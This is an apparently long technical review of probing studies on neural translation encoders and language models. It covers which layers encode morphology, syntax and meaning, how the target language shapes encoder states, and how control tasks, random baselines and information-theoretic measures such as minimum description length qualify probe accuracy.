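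A breakdown by type of tag suggests that the benefit of higher layers depends more on how much context a decision needs than on whether it is about meaning. The biggest gains were for discourse relations, such as whether "and" joins two clauses or whether a comma introduces a description of the person just named. These decisions often depend on a long stretch of the sentence. Layer 1 was better for words of necessity, possibility and negation ("must", "may", "not"). There are few such words and most are unambiguous, so a probe can memorise them. Layer 4 had no significant advantage in telling people, places and organisations apart, although that is surely a matter of meaning.

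### Inferences from whole sentences

Deciding whether one sentence follows from another is a harder test of meaning. Poliak, Belinkov and colleagues trained models to translate from English into Arabic, Spanish, Chinese and German in *On the Evaluation of Semantic Phenomena in Neural Machine Translation* (2018). They represented each sentence by joining the encoder's final forward and backward states, then trained a linear classifier on pairs of these vectors to predict whether the second sentence follows from the first.

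The sentence pairs tested three abilities. The first set tested inferences about participants in an event, such as whether "Berry Rejoins WPP Group" implies that Berry was sentient, which it does. The classifiers reached 72.1% to 74.2%, compared with 65.4% for always guessing the more frequent answer. The second set replaced words with possible paraphrases, and the classifiers scored 54.3% to 56.2%, slightly below the majority baseline of about 57%. The third set required identifying who a pronoun refers to, as in "Sara adopted Jill, she wanted a child", and the classifiers scored 50%, which is chance.

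The failure on pronouns is weak evidence about translation in particular, because a neural network trained directly on that task, without a translation encoder, scored 49.5%. The dataset had only about 2,000 training examples, and these were designed without grammatical cues, so solving them required knowledge of the world. On paraphrases, however, the same kind of network reached 80.5%, which suggests that the translation encoders' sentence vectors were a poor basis for that task.

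Even the success with event participants is weak evidence. The classifiers beat the majority baseline on only six of 16 properties, including awareness and volition. These properties tend to belong to whoever performs an action, usually the grammatical subject, so the vectors might record syntax rather than meaning. In separate work, Poliak and others found that a model that read only the second sentence of each pair beat these classifiers on the participant and paraphrase sets. The data therefore contain clues unrelated to inference, and Poliak and colleagues acknowledged that this undermines the majority baseline as a standard. Their main experiments also didn't compare layers, so they can't show whether meaning is encoded in higher layers than word structure.

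### Long-distance relations

In their 2019 article, Belinkov and colleagues compared morphology, syntax and semantics across four-layer encoders, using a logistic regression as the probe. Two of the tasks concerned relations between words. For these, they joined the states of two related words into one vector and trained the probe to name the relation. In "Obama receives Netanyahu", for example, "Obama" is syntactically the subject of "receives" and semantically the one who acts. The researchers specified which words were related and which was the head, so the probe only had to label the relation.

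Morphological tags were again easiest to predict from layer 1, and accuracy usually declined gradually in higher layers. Syntactic relations were easiest to predict from layer 4 in all systems except the French one, where layer 3 was best. Semantic relations were also easiest to predict from layer 3 or 4. These results support a distinction between properties of single words and relations between words, but not between structure and meaning, since predictions of both syntactic and semantic relations improved with depth. The researchers also wrote that they had not noticed a clear separation between syntactic and semantic properties.

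The distance between the two words explains more of the pattern. Without context, accuracy on syntactic relations dropped quickly as this distance grew. The difference in accuracy between near and distant pairs was still as much as 25 points in the low layers, but under five in the high layers. Relations that often span many words, such as those between clauses or between items in a list, gained up to 20 to 25 points from layer 1 to layer 4, while the link between a noun and its article hardly gained at all.

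Semantic relations showed much the same pattern, with one exception. Words like "However", which relate a clause to the preceding text, were on average 7.7 words from their verb, more than twice the overall average. Yet higher layers barely helped to predict these relations, because a probe can memorize the few words involved.

Stacking layers doesn't produce this improvement by itself. In encoders with random weights, accuracy on syntactic relations rose from the embeddings to layer 1 and then fell sharply. An autoencoder's accuracy improved with depth but reached only about 80% at layer 4, compared with 88% for the translation models.

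The division between layers was also far from complete. One task used "supertags", which describe the phrases a word can combine with. In the English-German encoder, accuracy on supertags rose from 88.15% at layer 1 to 89.50% at layer 4, but a probe that received all four layers scored 91.60%. Combining layers also beat the best single layer when the target language was Czech, French or Spanish. Some of this advantage may come from the larger probe, which had four times as many inputs. But the combination also beat each individual layer on morphology, so the upper layers probably add some information about morphology too.

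The 2017 claim held up best for word structure. Morphology is usually easiest to predict from the first layer of an LSTM translator, though often by a small margin. Higher layers make long-distance relations easier to predict, whether semantic or syntactic, so the claim about meaning held up only in a weaker form. The 2019 article did not test transformers, but it cited a 2018 study by Raganato and Tiedemann that found a similar order in transformer translators, with parts of speech and simple syntax in lower layers and semantic tags in higher ones.

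### A decoder result that reversed

The 2017 morphology study by Belinkov and colleagues also examined the decoder. The researchers gave the decoder the correct translation one word at a time, saved its states, and trained a probe to tag the target words. In the version published at the 2017 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, they reported very low accuracies and concluded that the decoder "learns very little about word structure". A later revision gives accuracies close to the encoder's.

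| Translator | Decoder accuracy, original | Decoder accuracy, revised |
|---|---|---|
| English–Arabic | 43.93 | 86.71 |
| English–German | 53.6 | 94.3 |
| English–Czech | 36.3 | 71.9 |
| German–English | 53.3 | 93.3 |
| French–English | 54.1 | 94.4 |

An appendix to the revised paper repeats the old numbers but describes them as accuracies for predicting the tag of the *next* word. This suggests a mismatch between states and labels. Suppose the decoder has just received "homme" and is about to produce "dort". Its state then could count as the state of either word. The original probe apparently had to predict from it that "dort" is a verb, whereas the revised one had to predict that "homme" is a noun. The 2019 article makes the second convention explicit.

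The episode is worrying because the original numbers seemed to make good sense. The researchers had argued that a decoder could produce correct word forms by being a good language model, without learning much morphology, and that attention greatly reduced what it had to do. A further experiment appeared to confirm this, since removing attention raised the decoder's accuracy from 43.93% to 50.38%. In the revised version, removing attention lowers it slightly, from 86.71% to 85.54%. Character-based input, which had made almost no difference to the decoder, now raises its accuracy from 86.71% to 91.11%. The encoder results stayed the same.

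So shifting the pairing of states and labels by one position changed accuracy by about 40 points, while the choice of layer mostly changed tagging accuracy by about one point or less. Smaller choices also matter, such as how to combine the states of a word's characters or subwords into one. In the 2019 experiments, averaging the character states of Russian words gave 84.4% on morphological tags. Using the forward state at the last character and the backward state at the first, so that both covered the whole word, gave 88.8%. Poliak and colleagues found that building sentence vectors differently changed which target language performed best. A claim that one layer "contains more" of a property is therefore safe only if it holds under several reasonable ways of extracting the states.

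### Layers in newer language models

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, asked a related question about newer networks. They tested 25 models, from BERT, a 2018 text encoder, to Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters. None is a translation encoder. Most are decoder-only language models, and the one encoder-decoder, mT5, is general-purpose. The results show what can happen in deep transformers but can't confirm or refute the findings on LSTM translators.

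Li and Subramani separated two properties of a word, its inflection and its lexeme. The inflection is the word's grammatical form, such as past tense or plural, so "walked" and "jumped" have the same inflection. The lexeme is the dictionary word behind the form, which "walked" shares with "walk". They trained a linear probe and a small neural probe at every layer, using text in English, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish.

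The linear probe predicted inflection well at every layer, with accuracy between about 90% and 100% in English and between about 80% and 90% in Turkish. Grammatical form is therefore not concentrated in the lower layers of these models. Lexemes, or word identities, became harder to predict with depth. The drop was largest in Turkish, from about 95% to 25%, while in Russian and Chinese accuracy was still 60% to 80% in the later layers.

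This doesn't mean that meaning fades too. A probe for lexemes has to choose among far more labels than a probe for inflection, and rare words accounted for many of its errors, so part of the contrast may come from the lexeme task being harder. Li and Subramani also tested their probes with random labels, assigning one to each word form. On inflection, the probes did 40 to 60 percentage points better with the real labels than with the random ones, but on lexemes the difference was close to zero. This is largely to be expected, because a word form usually belongs to one lexeme, so a probe that recognises the form can learn its lexeme or a random label about equally well.

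Accuracy also depended on the choice of states. Li and Subramani mainly used the residual stream, the running vector to which each part of a transformer adds its output. In the middle layers, lexeme accuracy was roughly 60% to 90% from the residual stream but only 20% to 40% from the outputs of the attention heads. For words split into several subwords, they used the last subword's state, and they note that this may not suit every model.

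## Whether the target language changes what the encoder learns

An encoder learns only from the translations it helps to produce, so its states might hold different facts about the source language depending on the target. For example, the gender of the French noun "pomme" (apple) helps predict the right Italian article, but English uses "the" regardless of gender. Several teams tested this by keeping the source sentences the same and changing the target language, and their results differ. One study found that the best states for tagging came from translating into English, which has little morphology. Another found a strong effect of the target, but only on grammatical gender, and a third found almost no effect on syntax.

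### The same Arabic sentences in three translations

In their 2017 study of morphology, Belinkov and colleagues trained translation models on the same Arabic sentences with English, German or Hebrew translations. The probe tagged Arabic words best from the encoder that translated into English, then from the German one, then from the Hebrew one. The order was the same for part-of-speech tags and full morphological tags, with differences of about two or three points. Hebrew might have been expected to teach the encoder most about Arabic word structure, because its rich morphology is similar to that of Arabic and many Arabic distinctions carry over. German also has a rich morphology, but a different one.

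The researchers suggested that the English translator was simply better, which would fit its higher BLEU score. But BLEU scores for different target languages are hard to compare, and a low score for Hebrew may reflect the decoder's errors on Hebrew word forms rather than a weak encoder.

They also trained an Arabic autoencoder on the same data. It reproduced the test sentences almost perfectly, with a very high BLEU score, but its states were worse for tagging than the translators' states. Two other source languages gave the same result:

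| Source language | Tagging accuracy, into English | Into Arabic | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 93.5 | 92.7 | 89.3 |
| Czech | 75.7 | 75.2 | 71.8 |

Like Shi and colleagues' autoencoders, this one can copy a sentence well without learning states from which a probe can easily read grammar. Belinkov and colleagues concluded that a better translator learns more informative states, but only if it is translating rather than copying. That is plausible, but the autoencoder also shows that a high BLEU score doesn't guarantee high tagging accuracy, so BLEU is a weak explanation for the ranking of English, German and Hebrew.

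They also concluded more generally that translating into languages with less morphology gives better source states, but their next study, on semantic tags, is evidence against this. In that study, Belinkov and colleagues translated from English into Arabic, Spanish, French, Russian and Chinese. Chinese has almost no inflection, yet it was the worst target for part-of-speech tagging. Accuracy at the top layer was 90.5% with Chinese and between 92.0% and 92.5% with the other four languages.

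The second study also tested whether the size of the effect depends on the amount of training data. With 200,000 sentence pairs, roughly as many as in the Arabic experiment, part-of-speech accuracy ranged from 88.6% to 90.0% across the four targets other than Chinese. With two million pairs, the range shrank from 1.4 points to 0.5. The researchers concluded that the effect of the target language diminishes as translators improve. Chinese was again an exception, as its gap from the best target fell only from 2.6 points to 2.0.

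### Gender in French

Bisazza and Tump (2018) argued in *The Lazy Encoder* that a tag mixing many features gives only limited insight, so they trained a separate probe for each feature. Their source language was French. In "Les arbres sont hauts" (the trees are tall), the noun is plural, and so is its translation in Italian, German and English. Gender matches across languages less reliably. "Pomme" is feminine, like Italian "mela", but German "Apfel" is masculine and English "apple" has no grammatical gender.

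They trained three-layer LSTM translators with attention on 1.3 million French sentences from the European Parliament, all of which had translations into Italian, German and English. The BLEU scores were 32.6 for Italian, 25.4 for German and 39.4 for English. They then used logistic regressions to predict the number and gender of nouns and adjectives and the tense of verbs, from either a word's embedding or its state in the top layer. The labels came from a French lexicon, and the researchers left out words that were ambiguous for the feature being predicted.

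Every occurrence of "pomme" has the same embedding, so a probe trained on the word can memorise that it is feminine. Bisazza and Tump found that even an arbitrary label was easy to predict in this way. They therefore randomly split the 30,000-word vocabulary in half, trained the probes on words from one half and tested them on words from the other. They repeated this with five different splits and averaged the results.

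With no shared words, the embeddings were no better than the majority baseline for any of the three features, even for frequent words, while the encoder states were clearly better. Bisazza and Tump concluded that the translation models capture morphology in context rather than as a property of the word. In French, the context often makes this easy. For example, "la" before "pomme" shows that the noun is feminine.

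The embeddings still contain information about gender, because once ambiguous words are removed, anyone who can identify a word from its embedding can look up its gender in a dictionary. The result means that the embeddings of feminine nouns share no pattern that a linear probe can learn from some nouns and apply to others. Bisazza and Tump found even this surprising, because earlier work had found such patterns in embeddings trained on French text alone.

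The target language made little difference to accuracy on number and tense, but a large and statistically significant difference to accuracy on gender. Gender accuracy was highest with Italian, whose genders usually match those of French, and lowest with English. German, which marks gender but often differs from French, was in between.

Italian is also the closest relative of French, which might explain its lead. To test this, Bisazza and Tump replaced every gender-marked word in the Italian translations with its masculine form and trained a new translator. Its BLEU score rose from 32.6 to 33.2, probably because the target vocabulary was smaller, but its accuracy on French gender was much lower than with ordinary Italian. The modified Italian is just as closely related to French, so most of the original advantage must come from gender marking in the translations.

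This is the best evidence in the debate because it changes only one property of the target language, whereas replacing Italian with English changes word order, vocabulary and much else at once. It also shows a translator's BLEU improving while its states become worse for predicting source gender, so BLEU can't be driving gender accuracy here.

Bisazza and Tump called the encoder "lazy" because it seems to learn grammatical features only to the extent that they transfer directly to the target words. Their evidence is good for gender but much weaker for number and tense, because all three target languages mark both. A lazy encoder would show similar accuracy across these targets, but so would one that learns number and tense whatever the target. Testing a modified version of Italian without plurals as a target would have helped to distinguish between the two.

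### Phrase structure in English

Chang and Rafferty asked the same question about syntax. They used about 11 million English sentences from United Nations documents, with translations into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish, and trained a four-layer, left-to-right LSTM translator for each target language. They also trained a sixth model with English as the target, which made it an autoencoder. A small neural probe then used the top layer's state at each word to predict the word's part of speech and the types of the three phrases above it in the parse tree.

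For each of the three phrase labels, accuracy varied by less than two points across the five foreign target languages, though the differences were statistically significant. The encoders also did well and badly on the same types of phrase. Chang and Rafferty calculated an F1 score for each type, and the scores for any two of these languages had a correlation above 0.98, even though BLEU ranged from 24.9 for Chinese to 56.3 for Spanish. They concluded that translation encoders learn similar source syntax whatever the target language, except for the autoencoder.

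However, similar scores don't prove that the encoders represent syntax in the same way, because some labels and sentences may be hard for any network of this kind. Chang and Rafferty also trained LSTMs of the same size directly on the phrase labels, without any translation, and measured accuracy on each sentence for the label three phrases up. These accuracies had a correlation of 0.84 with those of the translation encoders, almost as high as the correlations between encoders with different target languages, which were all above 0.85. For a conventional parser based on a probabilistic grammar, the correlation with the translation encoders was only 0.61. The shared architecture may therefore explain much of the similarity.

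Chang and Rafferty inferred from the errors that encoders rely on explicit cues, whatever the target language. Among the 50 sentences with the lowest accuracy, 16 either omitted a form of "to be", as in "He pronounced the homework finished", or put a description straight after a noun, as in "Grant, the star baker". None of the 50 best sentences had either feature. The best sentences did omit "that" before a clause six times, but five of those times the verb was of a kind that usually introduces a clause, which is itself a cue. They also contained many more infinitives and negations, which are clearly marked by "to" and "not". Sentence length could also explain the difference in accuracy, since the worst sentences averaged 21.7 words and the best only 9.3.

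### Why the answers differ

The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they measured different things under different conditions.

| Study | Source language and sentence pairs | What the probe predicted | Conclusion the design supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belinkov and colleagues, morphology | Arabic, about 0.2 million | Part-of-speech and full morphological tags | With little data, Arabic tags are slightly easier to predict when the target is English |
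| Belinkov and colleagues, semantic tags | English, 0.2 or 2 million | Part-of-speech and semantic tags | For most targets, differences shrink with more data |
| Bisazza and Tump | French, 1.3 million | Gender, number and tense separately | Gender marking in the target makes French gender easier to predict for new words |
| Chang and Rafferty | English, about 11 million | Parts of speech and phrase types | Phrase types are about equally easy to predict for five foreign targets |

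Accuracy on tags that combine several features can hide a change in one of them. Suppose that a full tag consists only of gender and number, and that the probe's errors on the two are independent. If the probe gets gender right 90% of the time and number 80%, it gets 72% of full tags right. It would also get 72% if the two accuracies were reversed, although the encoder would have learned something quite different. Part-of-speech tags usually leave out gender, so the feature that the target language affected most in French may hardly have counted in the other studies.

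The small differences in the Arabic experiment are also hard to interpret. Bisazza and Tump objected that they might not be significant, and Belinkov and colleagues reported no significance test for them. The published figures for other source languages allow a rough comparison. For Czech, the difference between English and Arabic as targets is half a point on about 20,000 test words, which is well within what chance can produce. The German difference of 0.8 points on 25,000 words is probably too large to be due to chance.

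Even a significance test would only partly settle whether the target language matters. Belinkov and colleagues' later tests covered chance variation between test words, Bisazza and Tump's covered variation between vocabulary splits, and Chang and Rafferty trained 20 probes for each label and encoder. None of them reported retraining a translator from different random weights, so it is unclear how much accuracy would vary between two translators with the same target language. A one-point difference between target languages might be no larger than that variation.

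Vocabulary overlap probably made the target language look less important in the other three studies, where the same words could appear in the probe's training and test data. If a probe has seen 80% of the test words in training and labels them correctly whatever the target language, a ten-point difference on the remaining words shrinks to two points overall. Bisazza and Tump's split removes the familiar words from the test set, so it shows the full difference. But low gender accuracy with English as the target then means only that the encoder states don't mark gender in a way that carries over to new nouns. A probe that had seen the nouns before might still do well.

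More training data reduced the general differences in tagging, but the gender result is hard to attribute to a lack of data. Bisazza and Tump's translation models trained on more than six times as many sentences as the Arabic models and still showed a large effect. The choice of source language probably matters more. English nouns have no grammatical gender, so a study of English syntax could not have found an effect like the one in French. Phrase structure, by contrast, may be useful for translating into almost any language.

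The architectures differed too. The Arabic encoders had two layers and the French ones three, and both took whole words as input. Chang and Rafferty's encoders had four layers and took subwords. They read only from left to right, so the state at a word could not reflect anything after it, which limited the prediction of phrase labels for every target alike. The form of the input may matter little, because Belinkov and colleagues found the same pattern across targets with characters as with whole words. In their study of semantic tags, they also varied the number of layers and the reading direction, but they averaged those results over the target languages, so it is hard to tell whether depth or direction changes the effect of the target.

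Belinkov and colleagues (2019) described the effect of the target language as small. They had found the same pattern with German and Czech as source languages, but acknowledged Bisazza and Tump's contrasting results and called for a more thorough study.

### Several target languages and transformers

Bisazza and Tump also trained a single translator for all three target languages, with a marker at the start of each French sentence indicating which to produce. Average accuracy on gender rose from 0.68 to 0.77, and the target language made less difference. Accuracy on number and tense did not change significantly, and BLEU fell slightly. They suggested that learning several tasks leads the model to learn linguistic features more consistently. The result also fits a lazy encoder, one that learns only what helps it translate. The same weights are used to translate into Italian, where gender helps,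 so the encoder's states may mark gender even when the output is English.

The effect of adding target languages can depend on the model's architecture. In *Are Multilingual Neural Machine Translation Models Better at Capturing Linguistic Features?*, Mareček, Celikkanat and colleagues (2020) trained models to translate the same 390,000 or so English sentences into between one and five languages, chosen from Czech, Finnish, German, Greek and Italian. In a recurrent network that compressed each sentence into a fixed number of vectors, adding targets made probes on these vectors more accurate on eight of ten tasks, including tense and the depth of the parse tree. In a transformer, accuracy improved only for tense and sentence length, and only a little. They suggested that the transformer had enough capacity to set aside part of its states for each language and so had less need for shared abstractions.

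Their encoders received no information about which language to produce. When a marker in the source sentence provides this information, the target language can change the encoder's states directly. *Languages Transferred Within the Encoder* (2024) found that the target language became the main influence on the states in the fifth and sixth layers of a multilingual encoder. *LCS* (2024) also found that the marker has its main effect in the top layers. These findings are compatible with small differences in probe accuracy, because researchers train a new probe for each encoder or target, and the probe can adapt if the same information has moved to a different part of the state.

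Later studies of gender in transformers again found differences between target languages. *Gender Bias in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2020) used English as the source language. Most English occupation names have no gender, so any clue must come from the rest of the sentence. The English–German system's states predicted gender better than those of any other language pair, by a margin of 30%, although the systems had similar amounts of training data from the same domain. Systems whose states held more information about gender also translated it more accurately.

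French gender can be easy to predict even when the target is English, the weakest case in Bisazza and Tump's study. In *Screening Gender Transfer in Neural Machine Translation*, Wisniewski, Zhu and colleagues (2021) used 3,394 French sentences of the form "L'actrice a terminé son travail" (the actress has finished her work), each with a different occupation or gender. They trained probes to predict the person's gender from the states of the words after the noun. At the top layer of a French–English transformer, accuracy was 85% to 91% at every one of these positions, including the full stop, compared with about 50% with random labels.

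This qualifies the earlier result but does not contradict it. English has no gender for apples, but it uses "her" rather than "his" for an actress, so the gender of people is partly transferable. The test was also easier in one respect, because about three-quarters of the sentences began with "le" or "la". A probe could therefore succeed by detecting traces of the article, without relying on a pattern that carries over from one noun to another.

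## What a classifier's accuracy does and does not show

The probes that predicted gender from "L'actrice a terminé son travail" were right 85% to 91% of the time. That figure is convincing mainly because similar probes reached only about 50% with random labels. A probe also learns from its training data, and a large one can reach high accuracy in ways that reveal little about the encoder. The probe that Belinkov and colleagues trained on Arabic part-of-speech tags, for example, had more than 250,000 weights.

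### Memorised words

Bisazza and Tump used a meaningless label to demonstrate the problem. They picked a random half of the 30,000-word French vocabulary and trained probes to predict, from a word's embedding, whether the word belonged to that half. A linear probe was right 86% of the time and a non-linear one 98%.

The probes could do this because most of the test words had appeared in training with the same embeddings. A linear probe on 1,000-dimensional vectors can learn any two-way labelling of 1,001 words, except in rare arrangements of the vectors. About a thousand frequent words make up most of an ordinary text, and a probe with a hidden layer can memorise labels for many more.

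Bisazza and Tump's remedy, splitting the vocabulary between training and testing, suits large classes such as nouns, where a pattern could carry over from known words to new ones. It suits articles and pronouns less well because there are few of them, and a probe that was not trained on "la" is unlikely to predict its gender from "un" and "mon". The split also separates only the words whose labels the probe predicts, so the same neighbouring words can appear in both training and testing. The state of "pomme" can carry traces of "la", and a probe could predict the gender of "pomme" by memorising that "la" goes with feminine nouns, even if the encoder merely passed on the neighbouring word.

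### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured memorisation instead of trying to prevent it. For each word in the vocabulary, they drew one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random, with common tags more likely, and gave the word this tag wherever it occurred. "Man" might become an adverb, for example, both in "The man sleeps" and in "Man the lifeboats". If $C(v)$ is the random tag of word $v$, the control task for a sentence is

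$$f_{\text{control}}(x_1, \dots, x_T) = (C(x_1), \dots, C(x_T))$$

Grammar is no help here. The probe has to recognise each word from its state and recall the tag, and it can only guess at words that were missing from its training text. Hewitt and Liang trained the same kind of probe on both tasks and defined selectivity as the difference:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on control labels}$$

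They used states from ELMo, a 2018 language model with two LSTM layers. It is not a translator, but its layers resemble those of the translation encoders of the time. These are the results for the first layer:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

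The large hidden layer improved tagging accuracy by a tenth of a point and memorisation accuracy by more than 21 points. Hewitt and Liang concluded that probes with hundreds of hidden units are larger than necessary. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain a probe, randomly switches off units during training, but it made little difference. Shrinking the hidden layer or training the tagging probe on fewer sentences worked better.

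Belinkov and colleagues' morphology probe had 500 hidden units, so much of its accuracy may come from memorising words. Their comparisons between encoders could still be sound, since they always used the same probe, but only if word identity is equally easy to read from all the states. This is not the case in ELMo, where the linear probe tagged slightly better from layer 1 than from layer 2 (97.2% against 96.6%) but had lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggested that layer 1 might lead because word identity is easier to read nearer the input. The same could be true of the 2017 translation encoders, where layer 1 led by 0.1 to 1.3 points.

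Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, objected that control accuracy depends on the network as well as the probe. They compared GPT-2 with a copy whose weights they had randomly reset. On random tags, a linear probe's accuracy fell from 48.8% with the trained network to 35.8% with the random one, and a probe with hidden layers fell from 69.6% to 45.7%. The trained states in effect encode the random tags, because they make words easy to identify and each word has only one random tag.

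For their third method, they trained a sequence of vectors to place before the text so that GPT-2 itself would produce the tag, without a separate probe. This prompting method had the lowest selectivity of the three, at 19.8 points against 24.4 and 40.8 for the probes. But on the random network it got only 13.1% of the real tags right, against 47.9% and 38.8% for the probes, which suggests that it learns the least by itself. Selectivity and the random-network test check for the same danger, yet the first ranked prompting worst and the second ranked it best. It is safer to treat selectivity as describing a probe together with particular states, as Hewitt and Liang did when they compared layers, than as measuring the probe alone.

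Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, had a more basic complaint, which is that a control task doesn't look like language. No word is ambiguous in it, and the best solution is a lookup table that guesses the most frequent tag for unknown words. If a share $u$ of the test words is new and the most frequent tag is right for a share $m$ of those, the table's accuracy is

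$$1 - u(1 - m)$$

If 4% of the words are new and $m$ is 25%, the result is 97%. Choosing the most selective probe therefore means choosing one that memorises poorly, even though learning a language requires memorising many words.

Selectivity can be negative. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to find the word on which each word depends grammatically. In the control version, each word type had one fixed target, which was the word itself, the first word of the sentence or the last. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports negative selectivity in the Pythia language models for two similar properties, the length of a word's grammatical link and its depth in the tree. Both depend on the whole sentence, so they are harder to read than a label attached to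 the word. Selectivity for both still rose steadily as the models trained. A negative value therefore shows only that the control task was easier, and a probe may still be able to read a lot of syntax from the model's states.

### What an untrained encoder already provides

Another check is to keep the real labels but replace the trained encoder with an untrained one. Zhang and Bowman trained LSTM encoders on the same English text for four tasks: translating into German, predicting the next word, producing the following sentence and copying the input. They compared these with an encoder that had random weights. They then trained a probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units to predict part-of-speech tags and 1,327 supertags, using either all the labelled sentences or a random 1% of them (roughly 400).

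The table gives accuracy at the better of the two LSTM layers, for encoders trained on five million sentences. The translator and the autoencoder used attention. The last row gives the accuracy of assigning each word its most frequent tag.

| Encoder | Part of speech, all labels | Part of speech, 1% | Supertags, all labels | Supertags, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 93.7 | 74.5 | 85.4 | 60.9 |
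| Autoencoder | 91.8 | 79.5 | 82.5 | 64.6 |
| Translator | 96.0 | 92.9 | 92.2 | 81.2 |
| Language model | 96.6 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 83.0 |
| No encoder | 89.9 | 81.8 | 71.6 | 62.3 |

The benefit of training an encoder on translation appears much smaller when the classifier has more labels. With 1% of the labels, the translation encoder's part-of-speech accuracy is 18.4 points higher than that of a random encoder, which does worse than the baseline without any encoder. The translation encoder's lead falls to 2.3 points when the classifier has all the labels.

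Zhang and Bowman tested whether random encoders do well because the probe memorises combinations of nearby words. They trained probes to identify a neighbouring word from a state, choosing among about 1,000 words of medium frequency. The random encoders beat every trained one. Probes therefore predict tags better from trained encoders even though they identify neighbouring words less well, so memorised word combinations can't explain the trained encoders' advantage on tags. This is some of the best evidence that learning to translate makes grammar easier to read from an encoder's states.

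A bidirectional language model trained on only one million sentences reached 96.4% on part-of-speech tags and 92.5% on supertags, slightly more than the translation model trained on five million. The translation model's accuracy is therefore not evidence that translation is unusually good at teaching syntax. Zhang and Bowman suggest that the language model may do better because it gets a training signal at every word of its input.

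With this remedy, it is hard to decide how much labelled data the probe should get. Depending on the amount, the translator's lead over random weights can be 2 points or 18, and neither amount is the right one. "Untrained" can also mean different things. Hewitt and Liang put a random LSTM on top of ELMo's trained word vectors, and a linear probe predicted random tags with about 76% accuracy from that network, against 71% from ELMo's first layer. Li and colleagues randomised all of GPT-2, including its embeddings, and control accuracy fell. The two networks differ in other ways too, but a random baseline that keeps trained embeddings is clearly harder to beat.

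### How much information there is to find

Pimentel and colleagues asked what a probe would measure if it were perfect. Their answer starts from the mutual information between the state $R$ and the label $T$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and $H(T \mid R)$ is what remains once the state is known. An encoder computes its states from the sentence $S$ and nothing else, and processing can't add information about a label, so

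$$I(T;R) \le I(T;S)$$

If no two sentences produce the same states, one can in principle recover the sentence from the states. The states then contain exactly as much information about parts of speech, tense or syntax as the sentence does, whatever the encoder has learned, so even a perfect probe would reveal nothing about the encoder, only something about English. Pimentel and colleagues assumed that different sentences always produce different states, and Nikolaou and colleagues later proved that this almost always holds for decoder-only transformers.

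Real probes are imperfect, and their errors have a definite effect. If $H_q(T \mid R)$ is a probe's average loss, in bits per label, then

$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

and the gap between the two sides shrinks as the probe improves. Anyone who wants to know the amount of information should therefore use the most accurate probe available, however complex. Pimentel and colleagues saw no difference, on this view, between a probe that finds linguistic structure and one that learns the task.

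They tried this on BERT in 11 languages, training 50 probes for each estimate and keeping the best. As a control they used fastText, which gives each word a single vector regardless of context. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. Knowing the word's fastText vector reduced this to 0.39 bits, and knowing its BERT state reduced it to 0.23. But in six of the 11 languages BERT's estimate was no better than fastText's, and in Turkish it was worse by 0.13 bits. For labels of grammatical relations, BERT did better in every language, but by at most 12% of the total uncertainty.

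No information can actually be lost here, because the state determines the word and the word determines its fastText vector. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows that the error in such a comparison is the difference between the two probes' shortfalls, so it is small only when both probes fit about equally well. In Turkish, with about 38,000 training words, BERT's states were evidently harder for the probe to learn from, so a method designed to measure the amount of information instead measured how easily a probe could extract it.

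It is reasonable to ask how easily information can be extracted from a translation encoder's states, because the decoder is also limited in how it can extract that information. Pimentel and colleagues agreed that future work should study ease of extraction, but they did not define it. The number of layers in a probe is not an adequate measure, since a network with one hidden layer can represent almost any function if the layer is big enough.

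### Measuring the effort in bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed such a measure. Suppose that two people both have the encoder's states, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct label $y_i$ the probability $p(y_i \mid x_i)$ for state $x_i$, the labels cost

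$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

A label that the probe predicts with 99% confidence takes 0.014 bits to send, and one at 50% takes a full bit. But the receiver doesn't have the trained probe, so the message length has to account for that as well. Voita and Titov accounted for it in two ways.

The variational code transmits the probe's weights. It treats each weight as a range of acceptable values, so that a weight that needs little precision costs few bits, and training minimises the cost of weights and labels together. The online code never sends the weights. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels without any probe. Both people train the same probe on those labels, the sender uses it to encode the next block, and they repeat this with larger and larger blocks until all $n$ labels have arrived. With $K$ possible labels and blocks $B_1, \dots, B_S$, the total is

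$$L_{\text{online}} = |B_1| \log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{S} \sum_{i \in B_j} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{j-1}(y_i \mid x_i)}$$

where $|B_1|$ is the number of labels in the first block and $q_{j-1}$ is the probe after training on all the blocks before $B_j$. A probe that learns from few examples makes the later blocks cheap. The method thus replaces Zhang and Bowman's choice between 1% and 100% of the data with a sum over many training sizes.

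Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, which has very low selectivity. Each cell gives the result for real tags, then for random ones.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy | Variational code (kbits) | Online code (kbits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (embeddings) | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

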